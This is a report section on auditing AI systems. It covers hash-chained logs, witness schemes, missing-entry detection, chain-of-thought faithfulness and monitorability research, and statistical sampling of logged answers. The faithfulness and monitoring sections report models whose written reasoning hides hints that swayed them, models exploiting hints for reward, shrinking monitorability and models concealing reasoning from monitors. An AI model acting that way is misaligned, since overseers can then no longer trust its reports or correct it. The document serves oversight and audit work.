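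Each extra hash in a proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Eight entries need 3 hashes, because 2³ = 8. Thirteen hashes cover only 8,192 entries, so a log of 10,000 needs up to 14, which take up 448 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites Crosby and Wallach, who designed an early log of this kind and calculated that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

The auditor must also check that a longer log still contains the old one unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of P and M, because entries 7 and 8 did not exist yet. The team now sends P, M and N. The auditor hashes P and M to rebuild the old root, then hashes M and N to get Q, and P and Q to get the new root. If the results match the saved root and the log's current root, the first six entries are the same and in the same order. This is called a consistency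 proof, and for 10,000 entries it takes at most 15 hashes.

The log's operator regularly signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, producing a signed tree head. An operator who later changes an old entry can't produce a valid consistency proof from an earlier tree head, and can't easily deny having signed that tree head.

### Certificate Transparency

The main working example of such a log comes from web security. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed file linking the site's cryptographic key to its web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and one that is careless or hacked may give an impostor a certificate for the bank's address. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that the bank can find out.

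*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes how certificate logs work. An authority submits a certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers can refuse certificates that come without one. Website owners, or services acting for them, read the new entries and look for certificates they never requested. If the operator leaves a certificate out after issuing its timestamp, the signed timestamp is evidence of the broken promise.

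The document, RFC 9162, replaces the original specification, RFC 6962, but is still experimental. The general approach is well established and, according to *Right to History*, now protects billions of certificates.

The success of Certificate Transparency doesn't carry over easily to AI answers. Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log everything, because browsers may reject unlogged certificates. Most AI users would never notice that an answer was missing from a log. A website owner can also recognise a false certificate in its own name, whereas a bad medical answer may look fine to the person who received it. Finally, AI logs can contain private conversations, such as those about chest pain, whereas certificates are public documents.

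### Showing different logs to different readers

A dishonest operator can keep two logs. Suppose the assistant gave a dangerous answer and the user complained. The operator can show the user a log that includes the answer and show the auditor one that omits it. Each log has its own root, so the user and the auditor each receive proofs that pass verification.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can evade their checks by showing different readers inconsistent logs, and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers could catch the operator by exchanging the signed tree heads they received, since two with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the logs were inconsistent. Engineers call this exchange "gossip", but Laurie and colleagues describe it as an active area of research and leave it out of their specification.

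Another remedy is to have outside organisations, called witnesses, countersign the tree heads. Before signing a new tree head, a witness requires a consistency proof linking it to the last one the witness signed. Checking the proof takes little work and doesn't require reading any entries, so the witness never sees private conversations. If readers accept only tree heads signed by three of five witnesses, two conflicting logs would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does.

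A professional body and a patients' charity could serve as witnesses for the example log, provided the team cannot replace them at will. They would confirm only that everyone sees the same log.

### Standards for the logs of AI agents

Several groups are adapting these methods to AI. The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, has published a general version of Certificate Transparency as a Proposed Standard. The document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a service that records signed statements about products and returns a receipt for each. Statements can range from a list of software components to a release approval, so an AI developer could use such a service to record that it had approved a model. Birkholz and colleagues note that a dishonest company can still sign a false statement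 but can't easily hide it later.

Proposals specific to AI agents are much less settled. They differ mainly in who writes the record:

- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a level of trust. A hash chain links the entries, and signatures are optional.
- Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, proposes a log of when agents are created, changed and withdrawn. The platform that governs the agent signs each entry, so the agent can't forge its own record.
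- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a draft on the IETF's website, wants independent custodians to hold the records, because operators can alter logs that they control.

Hood's arrangement protects the record from the agent, but if one company runs both the agent and the platform, an auditor of that company gains little. Emirdag's arrangement comes closer to what an auditor needs. But these are IETF drafts, which anyone can submit, and Sharif's and Emirdag's come from people at companies, CyberSecAI and VERIDIC. A product that "follows an IETF draft" may therefore follow a text the IETF has never endorsed.

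The international standards body ISO is also close to publishing *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which sets out requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. None of these documents can specify which records would settle a particular company's claim, so the auditor and the company have to work that out.

### What a log with valid hashes can leave out

Hashes and signatures protect entries only from the moment the assistant's software writes them. They do not detect a wrong time, a recorded reason that is not what produced the answer, or an answer that the software never recorded.

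Zhao gives a simple proof that an auditor who examines only the log cannot tell whether entries are missing. In one possible history, the advice assistant gave exactly the 10,000 answers in the log. In another, it also told a man with chest pain to lie down and wait, but the software did not record that answer. The log, hashes and signatures are identical in both histories.

The proof uses a simplified model in which the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and outside records are always accurate. Real teams could also invent good answers to raise their score, which would leave the auditor worse off than in the model.

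Zhao illustrates the argument with an invented company that claims "a person approves every external email" sent by its AI agent. The company's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance through a separate server. An auditor compares the agent's log with that server's log and with the log of the mail gateway that every external email passes through. For one email, the agent recorded that a user clicked to confirm, but the server's log shows no approval. If that log is complete, this email disproves the company's claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour is lost, so the auditor can't tell whether a person approved it.

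An auditor checks an agent's signed log and finds that all the hashes are valid. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the email gateway delivered four. The auditor can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. The company could have settled this by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

One reliable record of a violation disproves a claim that every action complied, but to support that claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed a violation wherever it happened.

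AI agents often fail that test because only one component writes their records. In all sixteen agent-building frameworks that *Hearsay* (2026) examined, that component was the harness, the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools. The researchers also ran fourteen tasks on five harnesses, altered some of the records, and asked AI models and a panel of people to examine them. Some readers identified what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but none noticed more than half of the alterations.

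The researchers then kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. According to Zhao, this ledger exposed all 28 of the omissions and fabrications they had planted, while a hash chain over the harness's own log exposed none. The sample is small, but the result is expected, because a hash chain protects whatever the harness writes, even if it is incomplete or false.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. Its system guarantees the integrity of recorded events but not that every event reaches the recorder. A product page that advertises a "tamper-proof audit trail" is unlikely to explain this difference to customers.

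### Ways to expose missing entries

The simplest precaution is to number the entries. *aiAuthZ* numbers its rows in sequence, and its checker reports any gap. This works best if the system assigns the number when the question arrives, before anyone knows whether the answer will be bad. If it numbers only the answers it keeps, the discarded ones leave no gap.

Receipts let users help. The assistant could give each user a signed receipt with the entry's number and hash, as the operators of certificate logs do. Anyone with a receipt could later ask for an inclusion proof. If the team deleted *k* entries and each affected user independently has a probability *p* of checking, the chance that at least one deletion comes to light is:

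1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 2% of users check their receipts and the team deleted 100 answers, the chance that at least one deletion is discovered is about 87%. If the team deleted only 5, the chance is about 10%. Receipts are therefore much more likely to expose large-scale deletion than the removal of a few disastrous answers, even though the latter may matter more. People who had a bad experience are perhaps more likely to check, but someone who died after bad advice can't. The team could also withhold receipts for some answers, unless the answers were shown through another company's app that displayed only those with receipts.

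Auditors can also compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. If the team rents its model from a provider, the provider's bill shows how many requests the team made. If the bill lists 10,400 requests and the log has 10,000 answers, the team has to account for the other 400, which may be tests or failed attempts. Even if the totals are equal, the auditor has to match individual entries and check for any missing from either record, because the team could have replaced 50 bad answers with 50 invented ones.

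The team must not control the outside record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log can reveal tampering but still leave its readers dependent on the operator if the operator runs it alongside everything else. A gateway run by a different department is better than nothing, but the same executive may be in charge of both departments.

Finally, the team can commit to its records and rules before it knows the results. If it deposits the root of its log with outsiders every night, it can't remove an answer unnoticed when a complaint arrives a month later. It can also publish hashes of the 12 rules and the grading instructions before the period begins. But a team could publish the hashes of ten different rulebooks and later reveal only the one that gives the best score, so the auditor should ask for a list of everything the team committed to, including what it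 never used.

### Which model produced the answer

Zhao's test of whether a deployed agent is the documented one is to compare the identifiers of its model, tools and controls in the run records with those in force. A mismatch would be strong evidence against the claim, but a match is weaker evidence for it, because the team's own software writes the identifiers. The live system may have used a cheaper model and still recorded the usual label, such as "model 4.2".

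A hash of the model's weights, the numbers set in training, identifies one file. If the team published that hash when it tested the model, an auditor can confirm that the team has the same file in storage, but the match doesn't show which file produced the answer given to the man with chest pain.

Remote attestation can help show that the model answering users is the one that was tested. Protected hardware measures the software on a machine and signs the result, and an outsider checks the signature. If the measurement includes the model's hash, the auditor can compare it with the tested version's. The same protected environment must also sign each answer, or the team could attest to one machine and answer users from another. The auditor still has to trust the hardware's maker. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a system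 for auditing agents that uses attestation as evidence of a record's origin and a transparency service to make the record's existence hard to deny.

Cryptographers can also construct a proof that a particular model computed a particular output, and an outsider can check this proof without seeing the model. But producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the output.

Without either kind of proof, an auditor can send the same few hundred questions to the live service and to the tested model and compare the answers statistically. A clear difference suggests something has changed, though it may be the prompt or the settings rather than the model. The comparison provides little evidence about the months before the test, and a team that recognises the auditor's questions could send them to the tested model. If the team rents its model, the auditor will need evidence from the provider.

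### Privacy and redaction

A log of medical questions can't go on a public website without safeguards. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata instead of raw text where possible, keeping fuller logs under stricter access controls, and recording who views the logs. But an auditor judging answers needs the text of at least some conversations, so the team must keep those.

Publishing only the hashes can still reveal private data. If a log includes the hash of a user's date of birth, anyone can hash all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and look for a match.

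A commitment avoids this by adding a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

commitment = H(salt, text)

The team publishes the commitment and keeps the salt and the text private. Outsiders can't test guesses about the text without the salt. When an auditor selects the entry, the team hands over the salt and the text, and the auditor recalculates the hash and compares it with the commitment. The team can't substitute a better answer because it can't find another text that matches.

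With a separate commitment for each field, the team could reveal the time, the model version and the cited rule for all 10,000 entries, and the conversations only for the auditor's sample. *Agent Flight Recorder* has a similar aim, with encrypted contents that the operator can disclose one event at a time.

Commitments also let a team delete personal data without breaking the log. The team destroys the text and the salt but leaves the commitment in the tree, so all the other proofs still work. *aiAuthZ* similarly erases the encrypted contents of old rows after a set period, but keeps the rows and adds an entry recording the redaction. The remaining hashes need salts too, or someone might still recover a short or predictable text by guessing.

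A dishonest team can also hide failures by redacting them and citing a legitimate reason. Suppose the team redacts 200 of the 10,000 answers, and the auditor finds that the other 9,800 were all justified. The true rate could be between 98% and 100%, so the auditor can't confirm the claim of at least 99%. If the 200 include most of the 50 emergency answers, the auditor can conclude almost nothing about emergencies. The team can largely avoid this problem by redacting on a fixed schedule instead of choosing entries one by one, and by letting the auditor draw a sample before each scheduled redaction.

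## Whether the recorded reason is the real reason

Even if the example log is complete and unaltered, every reason in it could be false, because hashes protect whatever text the software put in the reason field.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces its readers, without being faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition of faithfulness as agreement between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. If an AI assistant recommends calling an ambulance because "the symptoms suggest a heart attack", a doctor who reads this can judge whether it is a good reason, but not whether it was the assistant's reason. Language models can write plausible reasons even for wrong answers, so plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness.

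Some researchers also confuse the recorded reason with the real one. Most of the evidence concerns "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Where the logged reason came from

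The auditor needs to know how the team produced the text in the reason field. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, complain that researchers study different records of a model's reasoning and draw conclusions as if the records were interchangeable. In the example log, the field could hold any of these:

- the raw reasoning that the model wrote before its answer
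- a summary of that reasoning, which may leave out doubts and changes of mind
- the explanation that the user saw, which the team may have tuned to be clear or persuasive
- a justification that the team's software requested once the answer was finished.

A justification written after the answer can't have produced it, though the justification may still be correct. If the software asks a model which of the 12 rules supports an answer, the model will probably find one whatever the answer was. An auditor can check this by substituting clearly wrong answers, such as telling the man with chest pain to lie down and wait. If the software gives equally confident reasons for those, the auditor can place very little trust in its reasons for the real answers.

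Reasoning written before the answer can also be a rationalisation, because the model may in effect have settled on the answer before it started writing. Researchers test for this by altering or removing the reasoning. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the reasoning probably wasn't needed to produce it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

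### The counterfactual test

An auditor who can't look inside the model can test a recorded reason by changing the factor it names, then separately changing one it omits, and seeing which change affects the output. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the auditor has to run each version of the question many times, using the model and settings recorded in the log.

Take the entry about the man with chest pain and a numb arm, where the logged reason is that the symptoms suggest a heart attack. Suppose that his daughter's message ended with "I think he needs an ambulance", which the reason doesn't mention. The auditor writes versions without her opinion, and versions in which the symptoms are a small bruise on his chest and an itchy arm. (The word "chest" stays in, so that the auditor doesn't change two things at once.) Here are some invented results, showing how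 often the assistant recommends an ambulance in 100 runs of each version:

| | With the daughter's opinion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain and numb arm | 98 | 44 |
| Bruise and itchy arm | 90 | 3 |

Removing the symptoms, which are in the logged reason, lowers the result from 98 to 90, while removing the daughter's opinion, which is left out, lowers it to 44. Without her opinion, the symptoms raise the result from 3 to 44. So the logged reason includes a real influence on this answer but omits the larger one.

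The omission matters because a relative who describes a heart attack without suggesting an ambulance would be told to call one in fewer than half of cases. The 50 emergency answers in the log wouldn't show this if all of those users had suggested an ambulance.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula from epidemiology to turn such results into a minimum rate of influence:

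R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

*p*₁ is the share of runs that give the answer when the factor is present, and *p*₀ is the share when it is absent. For the daughter's opinion, R = (0.98 − 0.44) / 0.98 ≈ 0.55. The assistant recommends an ambulance 98 times in 100 with her opinion and 44 times in 100 without it. The formula rests on the assumption that at most 44 of those 98 recommendations came about without her opinion's influence, which leaves at least 54, or 55%, that it did influence. The true share could be higher, because her opinion may also have influenced some of the other 44.

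None of this shows which group the logged answer belongs to. Bürger and colleagues say that such experiments cannot establish whether a factor influenced a particular response, so they make claims only about large sets of responses. An auditor can therefore report that the assistant's reasons are unreliable for questions like this one, but not that the reason in this entry is false.

The test has other weaknesses. The auditor has to guess which omitted factors to try, and may miss the one that matters. An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. For example, changing "father" to "mother" changes the patient's sex, which may be medically relevant. Small differences may also be partly due to chance. Bürger and colleagues sampled responses in batches of 1,000 and ignored effects of 8 percentage points or less, so they would have ignored the drop from 98 to 90.

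### The hint experiments

Researchers often run a version of this test by adding a factor themselves, confirming that it changes the answer, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. Young credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023. They took a set of difficult reasoning tasks and added biasing features to the prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

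In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an auditor shouldn't take a long, detailed rationale as a good sign. In the same study, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

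Young extended the experiment to 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another was that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

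The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases. The rate varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and by hint, from 35.5% for the one about an earlier conversation to 79.4% for the one about unauthorised access. Young ran each version only once, so some of the switches may have been due to chance.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The rate also depends heavily on the judging method. When Young searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A developer that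 advertises such a rate should therefore say which hints it used and how it judged the responses.

The rates also depend on which text the judge reads. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap across 10,506 cases. The acknowledgement appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An auditor whose log contains only the explanations shown to users would miss most of these influences, and an auditor who also had the raw reasoning would still miss some.

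### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava object that these experiments treat incomplete reasons as false ones. A model's computation involves so many small operations that any written account has to leave most of them out. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still describe other things that contributed to the answer.

To test this, the researchers repeated the hint experiment on three small models, where the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases under every condition. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. For one model and one type of hint, this changed the answer 60% of the time, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers although it never mentioned the hint. The researchers also had the models try repeatedly. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose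 to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or formatting.

An omission doesn't prove a reason false, but this is little help to the team behind the example log. The log contains one reason for each answer, and its readers never see the other 15 attempts. If the 12 rules require medical advice to depend on symptoms rather than on what the user wants to hear, a reason that omits the daughter's opinion hides a violation, even if the rest of it is accurate.

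### When a model has to write its reasoning down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) offers a more encouraging reply, treating written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a report. A model doesn't need the scratchpad to use a hint that simply states the answer, so there is no strong reason to expect the hint to appear in its written reasoning. But if the model has to work something out in writing to use the hint, that work should be visible.

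METR collected maths problems whose answers are hard to guess and, for each model, kept those the model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then added one of 131 clues to each problem. Some clues revealed the answer directly, while others had to be worked out, for example by counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. If the model now solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to decipher the clue, METR found only three where that reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

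This standard is looser than Anthropic's. Reasoning that attributes the numbers to a dream would pass if it shows the calculation. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful, even with complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and it concedes that this may have led them to mention the clues more often than usual.

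But METR also found that a reader can often tell that a model used a clue even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and correctly identified 96.2% of those in which it hadn't. o3 still detected about 99% when the clues were so easy that the models didn't need written reasoning to interpret them.

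Bürger and colleagues found an important limit to this reply. In one of their experiments, models had to choose between 10 thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. The researchers looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so the reasoning can't have rationalised an answer the model already had. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a factor in its written reasoning.

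This doesn't necessarily contradict METR. In METR's difficult cases, the model had to work out the clue in writing. In the thyroid cases, it had to work out the diagnosis in writing, but the patient's sex could influence that reasoning without appearing as a separate step. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to reveal a factor reliably when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. This is still a hypothesis, and their experiments covered only harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters.

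If they are right, the user's opinion, the patient's sex and the word "chest" are among the influences least likely to appear in the advice assistant's reasoning, because detecting them requires no working out.

### Monitoring the newest models

Monitorability is how well a person or another model can predict some property of a model's behaviour by monitoring it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured two components of it. Legibility is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a human would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both in 2025. But complete and readable reasoning can still be unfaithful. A sound argument for calling an ambulance would score well even if the daughter's opinion had determined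 the model's answer.

OpenAI's more recent results are worse. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types of test. In the first, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the third, it has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

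Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its reasoning was shorter and more often empty. But in two sets of tests, Astra did worse even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. One set tested how a patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", much like the invented entry about the ambulance. Astra's final answers in the same test cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. This reverses the pattern Young found in open-weight models, and is a good reason for an auditor to read both the reasoning and the answer.

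OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with Astra's release, states that Astra's monitorability had decreased. It adds that the results make it important to develop ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their chain of thought. Some models can also conceal their reasoning from monitors in tests.

The decline also weakens METR's argument, at least for the newest models. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models when researchers prevent it from writing any reasoning, so it needs the scratchpad for fewer tasks. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn off written reasoning, but the same ability might let Astra leave more out of its reasoning in ordinary use.

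Changes in model design could make this worse. Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra itself, because other companies might follow by building models whose reasoning humans can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

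An auditor can't yet assume that developers have measured faithfulness thoroughly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they measure and report faithfulness differently, so their results are hard to compare.

### What a logged reason is worth to an auditor

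Even a faithful record of a model's reasoning is useful only if the reader can spot the errors in it. Li and colleagues used a jury of three OpenAI models to assess other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one of the models assessed, the jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the human labels. An auditor who wants to use an AI model to review thousands of recorded reasons should first test whether it can detect bad ones.

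Successful monitoring also doesn't show that the reasons are faithful. In another of their studies, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

Logged reasons can still help an auditor find the cases worth investigating. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers in the example log depended on something the rules forbid, and a detector worked as well on this log as METR's did on maths problems. It would catch about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag 3.8% of the other 9,900, or about 376. The auditor would then investigate about 475 entries instead of 10,000, and about one in five would be a real violation. The detector would probably do worse on medical advice, especially if the log held only summaries, but even a much less accurate one could save a lot of work.

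An auditor should give a logged reason more weight when it is damaging than when it is flattering. If the reasoning reads "the user seems sure, so I will agree", that is fairly good evidence of a problem, though the auditor should still confirm it by rerunning the question with a different user opinion. The auditor should give little weight to a reason that cites the right rule and sounds sensible until someone has tested it.

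Li and colleagues suggest that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should label each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the example log, an auditor who had read the reasons but never changed a question could label "the log gives a reason for every answer" as supported, but would have to label "those reasons produced the answers" as assumed. If the team uses "justified" to mean that the assistant gave each answer for the logged reason, its 99% figure depends on that assumption.

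## Checking the outputs by sampling and re-running them

A reviewer spending ten minutes on each of the 10,000 answers in the example log would need nearly 1,700 hours, or about a working year, so auditors usually read a sample instead. The sample size depends on the claim, the risk of a wrong conclusion they accept, and the number of errors they find.

### How many entries to check

The auditor wants a test that a log with more than 1% unjustified answers would rarely pass. If exactly 1% are unjustified, an entry picked at random is fine with probability 0.99, and *n* such entries are all fine with probability 0.99^*n*. Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of being fooled, so:

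0.99^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

An auditor who checks 299 random entries and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the answers in the log were justified. This means the method passes a log with more than 1% bad answers less than one time in twenty. The chance that this particular log is good also depends on what the auditor knew about the team beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

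The size of the log hardly matters. The formula treats the log as endless, and for a log of 10,000 entries 291 would be enough. For ten million entries the auditor would still need only 299. The strictness of the claim matters much more:

| Claim | Entries needed, if none is bad |
|---|---|
| At least 90% justified | 29 |
| At least 95% justified | 59 |
| At least 99% justified | 299 |
| At least 99.9% justified | 2,995 |

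Many ordinary audits use sample sizes near the top of this table. A guide for government auditors from HUD, the US housing department, sets a minimum sample of 65 entries for a tolerable error rate of 5%, and 35 entries for 10%. A team whose auditors checked 65 answers and found no errors has evidence for about 95% accuracy, not 99%.

The PCAOB, which oversees audits of listed American companies, allows both statistical and nonstatistical samples in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, and requires professional judgement with either. But the team's claim contains a percentage, and an auditor who picks entries by judgement can't calculate how far the log's true percentage might be from the sample's.

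### When the sample contains errors

Suppose the auditor is testing the claim that no more than 1% of answers are unjustified, and finds 2 unjustified answers in 500 random entries. The sample's error rate is only 0.4%, but this is not enough to confirm the claim with 95% confidence. If the true error rate were 1.25%, a sample of 500 would still contain two or fewer errors about 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.25%. Accountants can look up such limits in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an American audit guide and gives 1.3% for 2 errors in 500 and 1.0% for none in 300.

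The two errors don't disprove the claim either. With 500 entries, the possible results fall into three ranges:

- 0 or 1 error supports the claim.
- 2 to 9 errors leave it undecided.
- 10 or more errors are good evidence that it is false, because a log that was 99% justified would produce that many only about 3% of the time.

An auditor who expects some errors should start with a larger sample, because supporting the claim takes 473 entries if one of them is bad and 628 if two are.

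The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose an auditor reads 299 entries, finds one error, and reads another 174 to bring the total to 473, passing the log if the second batch is clean. A log with 1% bad answers then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Auditors can extend a sample properly only if their plan allows for it from the start.

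Small samples can also fail honest teams. If only 0.5% of the answers are unjustified, well within the team's claim, 299 random entries will still include at least one bad answer 78% of the time. With 2,000 entries, the auditor could allow up to 12 errors, and the same log would pass about 79% of the time. A team that is confident in its log therefore has a reason to pay for a bigger sample.

### Rare answers that matter most

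The log has 50 emergency answers, so a random sample of 299 will contain one or two of them on average. The chance that it contains none is:

(9,950 / 10,000) × (9,949 / 9,999) × … (299 terms) ≈ 0.22

More than one time in five, the auditor would finish a statistically valid audit without reading a single emergency answer.

Stratified sampling avoids this. The auditor divides the log into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The auditor should read all 50 emergency answers. If only one of them is bad, an auditor has to read 48 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so reading fewer than 50 would save almost no work. A random sample still works for the other 9,950.

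When combining the strata, the auditor has to weight each by its size. Suppose 3 of the 50 emergency answers are bad, and so are 2 of 500 sampled from the rest. Adding these up gives 5 errors in 550, or 0.9%, but this counts the emergencies far too heavily. The correct estimate is:

3 + 9,950 × (2 / 500) ≈ 43 bad answers in 10,000, or 0.43%

The auditor should report this alongside the failure rate for emergencies, which is 6%. Users with chest pain care about the 6%.

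The emergency stratum contains only the answers that the team labelled as emergencies, so the auditor should also look for emergencies that the team missed. Searching the other entries for words such as "chest", "bleeding" and "unconscious" might turn up 400 that could form a third stratum. The auditor can add strata for other answers likely to have problems, such as those from the week of a rule change or those whose logged reasoning looks suspicious.

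Each stratum with its own percentage claim needs its own sample, so auditing many precise claims is likely to be expensive. If the team claimed 99% for each of its 12 rules, and each rule covered many answers, the auditor would have to read 12 × 299 = 3,588 entries even if all of them were fine.

### Who chooses the entries

All these calculations require the auditor to know each entry's chance of selection, so the results are meaningless if the team picks the sample. If 300 of the 10,000 answers in a log are unjustified, the team can still fill a sample of 299 entirely from the 9,700 justified ones.

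Even an honest team can skew the sample if it chooses which answers to send. It might send "typical" answers, recent ones, or those with complete records, and each choice could leave out the failures. EDRM (2015), in guidance for lawyers who search electronic documents, contrasts statistical samples with "judgmental" ones and notes that a sample chosen by a computer is also judgmental if the program uses a non-statistical method. Hand-picked entries are still useful for finding faults, but the auditor has to keep them out of the percentage.

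A sceptical reader may also suspect the auditor of choosing entries to suit the client. The auditor and the team can rule this out with a procedure that anyone can check:

1. The team deposits the root hash of the log and the number of entries with outsiders.
2. The auditor publishes the strata, the sample sizes, the number of errors allowed, and a formula for turning a random number into entry numbers. The auditor also names a future public draw, such as next Saturday's national lottery.
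3. After the draw, the auditor hashes the lottery numbers together with the number 1, divides the result by 10,000, and uses the remainder to pick the first entry. Hashing them with 2 gives the second entry, and so on, skipping repeats.
4. The team hands over those entries, each with an inclusion proof.

The order matters because a team that deposited the root after the draw could first rewrite the selected entries. If the auditor named the draw afterwards, they could try several past draws and use the one that gave the best sample. Anyone with the published formula can repeat step 3 and get the same entries. If the team can't produce a selected entry, the auditor should count it as a failure, or at least report the result with and without that failure, because replacing the entry would let the team keep bad answers out of the sample by failing to produce them.

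### Grading without seeing the team's verdict

A grader who starts with an entry's cited rule and reason is likely to judge whether the reason is acceptable instead of working out what the assistant should have said. That is a much easier test to pass. For example, if the logged reason for reassuring a patient is "the symptoms suggest indigestion", the grader may never think of a heart attack.

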